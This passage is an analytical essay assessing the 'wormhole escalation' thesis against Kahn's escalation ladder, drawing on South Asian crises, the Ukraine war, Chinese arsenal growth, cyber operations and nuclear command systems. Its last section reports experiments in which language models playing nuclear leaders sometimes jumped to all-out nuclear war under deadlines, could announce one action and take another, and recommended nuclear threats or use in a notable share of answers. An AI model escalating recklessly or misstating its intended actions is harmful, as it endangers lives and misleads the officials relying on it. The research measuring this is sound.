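Jaffery disagrees with parts of Hersman's thesis, or at least qualifies them. He thinks firebreaks still separate the levels of conflict in South Asia, because both countries lag behind in the new technologies. He also thinks uncertainty may make leaders more careful. If neither government can tell how the other would interpret an attack on a surveillance system that serves both nuclear and conventional forces, both have a reason not to attack such systems. Elsewhere in the essay, however, he says that a crisis would be more dangerous if one side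 could not interpret the other's moves. Both could be true, since uncertainty may discourage a first attack but increase the danger after one.

Finally, Jaffery cites the political scientist Vipin Narang, who argues that Pakistan once deliberately used the risk of escalation to bring in outside mediators, especially the United States. Hersman fears that such habits could pull a great power into a war, while Jaffery fears that the great power may stay out. India, for instance, might escalate because it expects American help, then find that Washington holds back for fear of a nuclear exchange. Jaffery also expects mediators to struggle with a crisis that is hard to recognize.

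The essay also contains some evidence against the thesis. Jaffery describes gray-zone acts in South Asia as triggers for conventional conflict, as in the ladder model of escalation. He also says that fear of conventional war turning nuclear guided Pakistan's behavior in 2019. He concludes that wormholes could "supplement" the traditional routes to escalation rather than replace them.

### The case for Kahn's ladder

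An obvious objection to Hersman is that she criticizes a version of the escalation ladder that Kahn did not defend, since he never said that one rung must lead to the next. Johnson counts skipped rungs among the ladder's limitations, but Kahn had already allowed for them, so they are not evidence for wormholes.

Hersman's Latvian remarks contain the reply that her real target is the habit of mind Kahn's readers picked up. Some evidence supports her. In *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies* (2022), Durkalec, Péczeli and Radzinsky of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, cite Kahn when they describe rivals who "steadily climb an escalation ladder." They divide the climb into five decisions, from nuclear signals to all-out war.

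But Durkalec and his co-authors start where they do because they report a growing consensus that a nuclear war would most likely grow out of a local or regional conventional war. If so, the wormhole is a less likely route to nuclear war than the one strategists already worry about. They are also less sure than Hersman that technology makes matters worse. AI that sorts intelligence, for example, could give a leader more time to think or make the leader overconfident.

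In *Reconstructing the Ladder*, a prizewinning student essay from 2022, Lo, Ng and Lo try to repair Kahn's escalation ladder. They point out that it has no rung for disinformation, although rung 8, for clandestine acts, comes close. They mainly argue that states build and destroy rungs through their weapons, public statements and habits, and that geography matters too.

After terrorists linked to Pakistan attacked India's parliament in 2001, the Indian army took so long to mobilize that Pakistan could prepare and other governments could step in. India then developed Cold Start, a plan for quick, limited strikes that would give Pakistan no excuse to use nuclear weapons. In 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a short-range nuclear missile. Many analysts saw the missile as an attempt to move nuclear use lower on the escalation ladder, so that even a small Indian attack would be risky.

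Pakistan's Nasr missile shortened the path from a border clash to nuclear war, which is what Hersman fears. But Pakistan did this openly, to deter India, and without disinformation. States can also lengthen that path. China and India have limited the use of firearms on their Himalayan border since 1996, and their soldiers have mostly fought there unarmed or with improvised weapons such as stones. This suggests that rivals can still create barriers to escalation when both want them.

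*Evaluating Escalation* (Lin-Greenberg 2023) took a more systematic approach. Lin-Greenberg surveyed foreign policy experts from several countries to build an escalation ladder that includes newer tools such as drones and cyberattacks. He classified each action by how visible it is and how much it involves a physical presence. Actions with more of both ranked higher, which fits PONI's 2019 exercises, where players were more cautious about aircraft than about underwater vehicles.

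Most online influence campaigns would rank low by this measure. That counts against Hersman's suggestion that rivals have no shared sense of how serious such acts are, if the experts resemble the officials who would have to respond.

Hersman could reply that a ranking agreed by experts might not hold between rivals in a crisis. The survey measures how escalatory people judge an action to be, and a wormhole would be a case in which an action that seems minor has enormous consequences. An American official may rank a rumor about warning satellites near the bottom, while a frightened official in Pyongyang takes it as preparation for an attack. This reply is fair, but it shows how hard her thesis is to test, because even if everyone agreed on the ranking beforehand, she could say that a real crisis would upset it.

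### The war in Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began the first large war after Hersman's article to carry a serious threat of nuclear use. A late 2022 essay in the Georgetown Security Studies Review compares the war's first eight months with Kahn's ladder but does not name Hersman.

Events fit the ladder fairly closely. Russia built up a political crisis over several years, then made sharper threats in January and February 2022 (rung 4) and massed troops on the border (rungs 5 and 6). Violence increased in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine (rung 8) before the invasion (rung 12). Missile attacks on civilians far from the front followed (rung 13). By October, Russian officials were hinting at nuclear weapons, which the essay connects with rungs 15 and 16. It concludes that "a handful of rungs" came late or not at all.

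Kahn put the breaking of diplomatic relations at rung 10, before a large conventional war, but Ukraine did not break relations with Russia until the day of the invasion. The essay suggests that the Ukrainian government wanted to avoid escalation and give Russia no pretext. This rung came late because a government chose to hold back, not because of technology.

The comparison is weaker evidence for the ladder than it looks, because anyone who knows how a war developed can usually find a rung for each event, and the essay allows for exceptions, as Kahn did. Hersman's thesis is also about rivals that both have nuclear weapons. Ukraine has none, so Russia had what the essay calls a near monopoly on escalation. The better test is Russia's confrontation with the United States and its allies, who armed Ukraine without sending troops to fight.

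That confrontation did not produce a wormhole either. One explanation, from Lo and colleagues, is that President Biden removed a rung from the escalation ladder when he announced publicly that American troops would not fight in Ukraine. This gave him more freedom to send weapons without alarming Russia. His statement acted as a firebreak at a time when Hersman expected firebreaks to disappear.

The war in Ukraine meets at most one of the four conditions of wormhole escalation. Russian threats arguably brought it to the strategic level, but the invasion was deliberate, it followed years of hostility, and the threats grew more frequent and more open during a long conventional war.

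Disinformation did come close to the nuclear threshold once, in October 2022, when the Russian government accused Ukraine of planning to build a "dirty bomb," which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The Georgetown essay calls the claim an obvious fabrication and a possible pretext for Russia to set off such a device itself. No nuclear use followed. Hersman had imagined lies that fool a government into escalating, but Russia was already at war and may have been preparing an excuse to escalate.

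In *False Sense of Supremacy*, Favaro and Williams (2023) used the war in Ukraine as a case study of how emerging technologies affect escalation. Marina Favaro worked at the AI company Anthropic, and Williams was by then at PONI. They thank Claeys and Younis, who had both written with Hersman, for research assistance.

Favaro and Williams argue that emerging technologies gave Russia a false sense of superiority before the invasion and then mostly failed to bring it victories. Russia therefore relied more heavily on nuclear weapons and nuclear threats, and they expect it may do so even more after the war, when its conventional forces are weaker. In their account, the danger comes from leaders' beliefs about what a technology will do for them.

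This path to nuclear danger is slow and runs through a conventional war, so it is nearly the reverse of a wormhole. Like Hersman's thesis, it involves misperception, though here the Russian leadership seems to have misjudged its own forces. It is hard to tell from a single case how much the technology mattered. *New Precision Strike Weapons in the Russo-Ukrainian War*, a later article in the *Texas National Security Review*, cites their finding as only part of the explanation for the invasion.

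Russia also used deepfakes in the war, within three years of Hersman's warning about them. Favaro and Williams are not surprised, because deepfakes are cheap compared with the other technologies they studied and suit Russia's long practice of information operations. They still warn against complacency, because new actors, new paths to escalation and shorter decision times could make another crisis more dangerous. Like Hersman, they want arms control to go beyond counting weapons, and they recommend paying more attention to how states behave.

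## PONI's work on AI and escalation, and the 2025 India-Pakistan crisis, 2024 to 2026

PONI has continued to use Hersman's term, mostly in passing. AI has not been a main subject of its reports. None of the ten reports that CSIS lists from January 2024 to November 2025 has AI in its title, and half deal with Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine or with European security.

Younger researchers have written more about AI. *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues 2025) collects 20 papers from a PONI program for graduate students and young professionals, three of them on AI in nuclear forces. Andrew Fishberg, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects AI to end up somewhere in NC3 and asks how officials could trust it. Because one error could be catastrophic, he wants proof of how a system behaves in the worst case, not just good average performance. Engineers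 are starting to provide such proofs for some kinds of AI. Fishberg also wants governments to extend the nuclear taboo to unverifiable AI, partly because he worries that they will adopt AI too early for fear of falling behind. He thinks traditional arms control fits AI poorly, since software is easy to copy and data centers are hard to monitor.

A proof that the software works would do less to address Hersman's worry about public trust in NC3, because it would not stop a rumor that the system had failed. It might help officials answer the rumor, though few citizens could check the proof.

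### Rungs and wormholes in PONI's recent work

For *Project Atom 2025* (Williams 2025), PONI asked five experts for competing strategies to manage escalation with China. In the introduction, Williams and two colleagues contrast the linear escalation ladder of Cold War scholarship with newer work on "nonlinear escalation wormholes," in which tools such as disinformation blur the boundaries between gray-zone, conventional and nuclear conflict.

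The same introduction describes China as "adding rungs to the escalation ladder." The Pentagon expects China's arsenal to grow from 300 warheads in 2020 to 1,000 by the end of the decade, and some of the new weapons have shorter ranges suited to a regional war. A country that can only threaten an enemy's homeland has few options between conventional war and an all-out nuclear exchange, and shorter-range weapons give it more.

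So the ladder is still useful as a list of options, which is how Kahn meant it. The new rungs could give leaders more places to stop, or tempt a leader to use a small nuclear weapon early. Hersman could still be right, because a government with many rungs might lose control anyway. But some of the remedies in the volume depend on levels of conflict that both sides can recognize. Mike Albertson wants military tools for each rung, and Adam Mount thinks public statements that define nuclear firebreaks may help control escalation.

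The contributors disagree about what could start a nuclear crisis. Rebecca Shrimpton counts cyberattacks and foreign interference among the possible flashpoints, as Hersman would. Mount sees only two scenarios that could lead to a general war or a nuclear crisis: Chinese aggression against Taiwan, and Chinese involvement after a North Korean attack on South Korea or Japan. If Mount is right, a disinformation campaign would reach the strategic level only where something vital was already at stake. Williams and her colleagues also cite a 2024 CSIS war game that escalated by the familiar route of conventional war, with China using nuclear weapons when its invasion of Taiwan was failing.

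They conclude that the United States may have to rely more on nuclear weapons in the region, a step Mount opposes. This differs sharply from Hersman's remedies of public education, realistic exercises and arms control. Northrop Grumman, which builds nuclear bombers and missiles for the United States, supported *Project Atom 2025*, according to CSIS's page for the project.

PONI discusses the thesis more directly in *Strategic Trends 2025* (Adamopoulos 2025), a survey of nuclear issues by ten contributors. One of them, Reja Younis, calls Hersman's wormhole "a more apt metaphor" than Kahn's ladder for a world where conflicts unfold in several domains at once. Younis has apparently changed her mind about firebreaks, which she and Hersman wrote in 2021 might be a relic of the past. She now writes that the nuclear firebreak is "not a relic of the past" but a more critical barrier, though a strained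 one.

Two episodes from 2025 seem to have persuaded her. In June, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 cheap drones and damaged or destroyed a significant number of bombers from Russia's nuclear forces. Russia responded with large drone attacks on Ukrainian cities, but not with nuclear weapons. Younis thinks this was because Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, so it did not face a choice between using its nuclear weapons and losing them. The other episode was the fighting between India and Pakistan in May.

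The survey also contains a rare example of online deception about nuclear forces. In 2021, American researchers discovered new missile silo fields in China. China then spent years trying to convince outsiders that they were not military sites, and many automated accounts claimed that one field was part of a nearby wind farm. Outside analysts continued to identify the sites as missile silos, and no crisis followed. In September 2025, China paraded the missiles that will probably fill them.

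### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On May 7, India struck what it called terrorist sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Four days of air combat, shelling, and drone and missile attacks followed. President Trump announced a ceasefire on May 10 and took credit for it, while India denied that anyone had mediated.

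According to Younis, this was the first time the two countries had fought each other with drones. India reportedly used SkyStriker and Harop loitering munitions, partly to disable Pakistani radars. These drones circle until they find a target and then crash into it. Pakistan reportedly used Chinese and Turkish drones to watch Indian troops and hit military sites. Players in PONI's 2019 exercises had approved drones only with limits on where they could fly, but India and Pakistan sent theirs deep into each other's territory.

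Younis worries that either side could have mistaken a surveillance drone for the start of an attack on a missile site or command post. PONI's 2020 study called this danger "provocation". The conditions for it were clearly present, but she does not suggest that anyone made the mistake.

Information was as confused as in 2019. On the night of May 7, both governments claimed to have shot down large numbers of drones and missiles. India said Pakistan was aiming at military sites, and Pakistan said India was attacking cities, including Karachi and Lahore. Younis argues that governments in such a crisis react to what they believe because they can confirm little, and that explosions over cities put leaders under public pressure to look strong. Hersman makes a similar argument about public pressure. But Younis does not trace any particular strike to a false report, and real drones would have frightened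 people even without disinformation.

The crisis met at most one of the four conditions for wormhole escalation. It was sudden once the strikes began, though India had waited 15 days after the attack in Kashmir. Both governments ordered their strikes deliberately. The fighting went from a terrorist attack to strikes on selected sites and then to wider attacks, without skipping the conventional level. It also stopped narrowly short of the strategic level. Younis thinks the two countries avoided a full-scale war because both understood that it could turn nuclear. This is a reasonable inference from the outcome, and it suggests that the firebreak between conventional and nuclear war restrained both sides.

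The ceasefire is also relevant to Hersman's fear that a regional war could pull in a great power. The United States mediated in the May 2025 crisis, or at least claimed to, but did not fight in it.

Younis warns that this good outcome could create an "illusion of manageability" that leads both governments to take greater risks next time. The warning is fair but hard to test, since she could read almost any crisis that ends well as a lucky escape. Her remedies are more specific than Hersman's proposed norms. She suggests hotlines for checking reports about drones, agreements to limit disinformation about drone incidents, and drone-free zones around nuclear sites and command centers, which would serve as new firebreaks.

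### Cyberattacks and trust in data

In spring 2026 the *Texas National Security Review*, which had published Hersman's article, ran a roundtable on emerging technologies. One contributor, Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, points out that research on cyberattacks and nuclear war has split into two camps. Scholars who start from nuclear theory mostly expect cyberattacks to make nuclear use more likely, while those who study actual cyberattacks, war games and surveys mostly find that cyberattacks do not make crises more violent.

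Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, tries to reconcile the two by looking at how states build their nuclear networks. She borrows from percolation theory, which describes how networks fail as they lose parts. The internet has so many small nodes and alternative routes that it can lose a great many at random and still work. A network with a few large hubs is faster and easier to control, but a few losses can bring it down. Schneider combines this difference with entanglement to predict which danger is greatest:

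| | Few large hubs, few routes | Many small nodes, many routes |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional systems entangled | Inadvertent nuclear use | Accidental nuclear use |
| Nuclear and conventional systems separate | Deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient, but slowest and most expensive |

Her reasoning depends on how certain the attacker is. If a rival's nuclear network is centralized and separate from everything else, an attacker knows what it is hitting and can expect lasting damage, so it has a reason to strike first. If the network is entangled, an attacker may hit a hub it thinks is conventional and leave the other side afraid for its nuclear forces. A network that is both dispersed and entangled is a less tempting target, but its complexity makes the effects of an attack hard to predict, which raises the risk of an accident.

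This complicates the view, shared by PONI's researchers, that separate systems had helped keep conventional and nuclear war apart. Schneider argues that separation reduces the risk of inadvertent escalation but can increase the risk of a deliberate attack. The hypotheses in her table come from theory, and she tests them mainly by analyzing how real sensors, weapons and command systems fit together.

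The United States no longer relies on a few satellites for early warning, so losing one sensor matters less, and AI can help fill the gaps. This makes the 2020 study's scenario of an attack on American warning satellites a little less alarming. But data from these entangled sensors passes through a small number of processing centers, which are attractive targets.

Schneider considers attacks that exploit trust in data the most dangerous. An official can see that a sensor has stopped working, but may act on false data without suspecting it. This danger is closer to the hacking threat that Hersman set aside than to the loss of public trust that worried her.

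Schneider's own war games weaken the case for accidents and misunderstanding as causes of escalation. In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, a May 2026 Texas National Security Review podcast, she says that uncertainty about cyberattacks made her players confused and anxious but also slowed them down. Giving players their own cyber weapons often made them more confident. An earlier study, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer 2023), likewise highlights confidence and "perhaps-misplaced certainty" as well as fear. Based on the evidence, she thinks deliberate escalation is the most likely route to war, and she says inadvertent escalation is very hard to prove.

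This counts against the wormhole thesis, which depends on unintended escalation. It better supports Hersman and Younis's 2021 warning about "information dominance", because a government that believes it can see everything may take more risks.

North Korea may be an exception. Schneider cites it as a weak nuclear state that something small, such as doubt about its control over its weapons, might lead to strike first. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law threatens preemptive use if its leaders judge that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is coming, and a false report could affect that judgment. The strike would be deliberate, but it might skip the conventional stage, and this scenario remains the most believable version of Hersman's argument.

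### How emerging technologies might help

Trinkunas and Lin's *Introduction* (2026) to the roundtable acknowledges that most contributors are pessimistic, at least about the near future. New weapons may threaten a country's ability to retaliate, and fast, unfamiliar systems leave leaders with less time to think. Under such pressure, people rely on mental shortcuts, and some trust a machine's answer too readily.

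Trinkunas and Lin cite an older example from the Cuban Missile Crisis. A bear at the perimeter of a base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off an intruder alert that spread to other bases. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm for the start of a war sounded by mistake, and an officer caught the error before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. The response was sudden, unintended and far out of proportion to its cause. But no adversary or disinformation was involved, and the alarm was so dangerous because the superpowers were already in a nuclear crisis.

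They also describe three ways emerging technologies could make nuclear war less likely. New tools may favor the defender. A country could feed false data to an enemy's sensors to hide its own mobile missiles, for instance, or replace a few vulnerable satellites with many small ones. Deception would be stabilizing, because an attacker that doubts its own information has less reason to strike first. Hersman hardly considers this possibility.

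Drones and precise long-range weapons may also let states achieve large military effects without provoking nuclear retaliation. Trinkunas and Lin see signs of this in the war in Ukraine, where Western governments have openly supplied advanced weapons and Russia has not responded with nuclear ones. They also suggest that Ukraine's success with these conventional weapons could persuade other countries that they can defend themselves without nuclear weapons. That would leave fewer of the small, fragile arsenals that worry Hersman.

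Trinkunas and Lin admit that it is too early to draw firm lessons. The argument from Ukraine also has a weakness, since a country under Russian attack might conclude that it should have had nuclear weapons. Still, they offer a serious alternative to the idea that every new technology erodes the firebreak.

### Language models on an escalation ladder

Recent experiments test how language models behave when they make the decisions themselves, which Hersman did not discuss. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers over 21 games and 329 turns. He adapted the 44 rungs of Kahn's escalation ladder into 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only descriptions of them, without numbers or a ranking.

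Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an actual one, which could be different. Occasionally the program replaced the chosen action with a more escalatory one. It told the model whose action was replaced that this was an accident, but showed the opponent only the action. This part of the design closely resembles inadvertent escalation.

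The models mostly moved up through intermediate rungs, but under a deadline GPT-5.2 and Gemini could jump from conventional operations to strategic nuclear war. Deadlines also raised GPT-5.2's win rate against its rivals from zero to 75 percent and lowered Claude's from 100 percent to 33 percent. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. No model gave way or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence.

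The jumps show that a player with every rung of the escalation ladder available may still skip some when it is about to lose. The mechanism differs from Hersman's because the models chose to escalate, started from open military operations, and faced no disinformation campaign against their citizens. Twenty-one games between three models are also little evidence of how human leaders would behave.

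Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI, ask a narrower question on a much larger scale in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, a model advised a real nuclear-armed state and picked one of five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. Each answer was a single choice, so a model had no sequence of escalation steps to climb or skip.

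The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. When the researchers gave a model the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of prompts.

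Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues caution that such differences between countries may be strategically appropriate, and their study cannot show whether they are. But an American official who used one of these models to predict North Korea's next move might expect a nuclear threat and prepare for one. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that promise does not cover the software that helps write their assessments.
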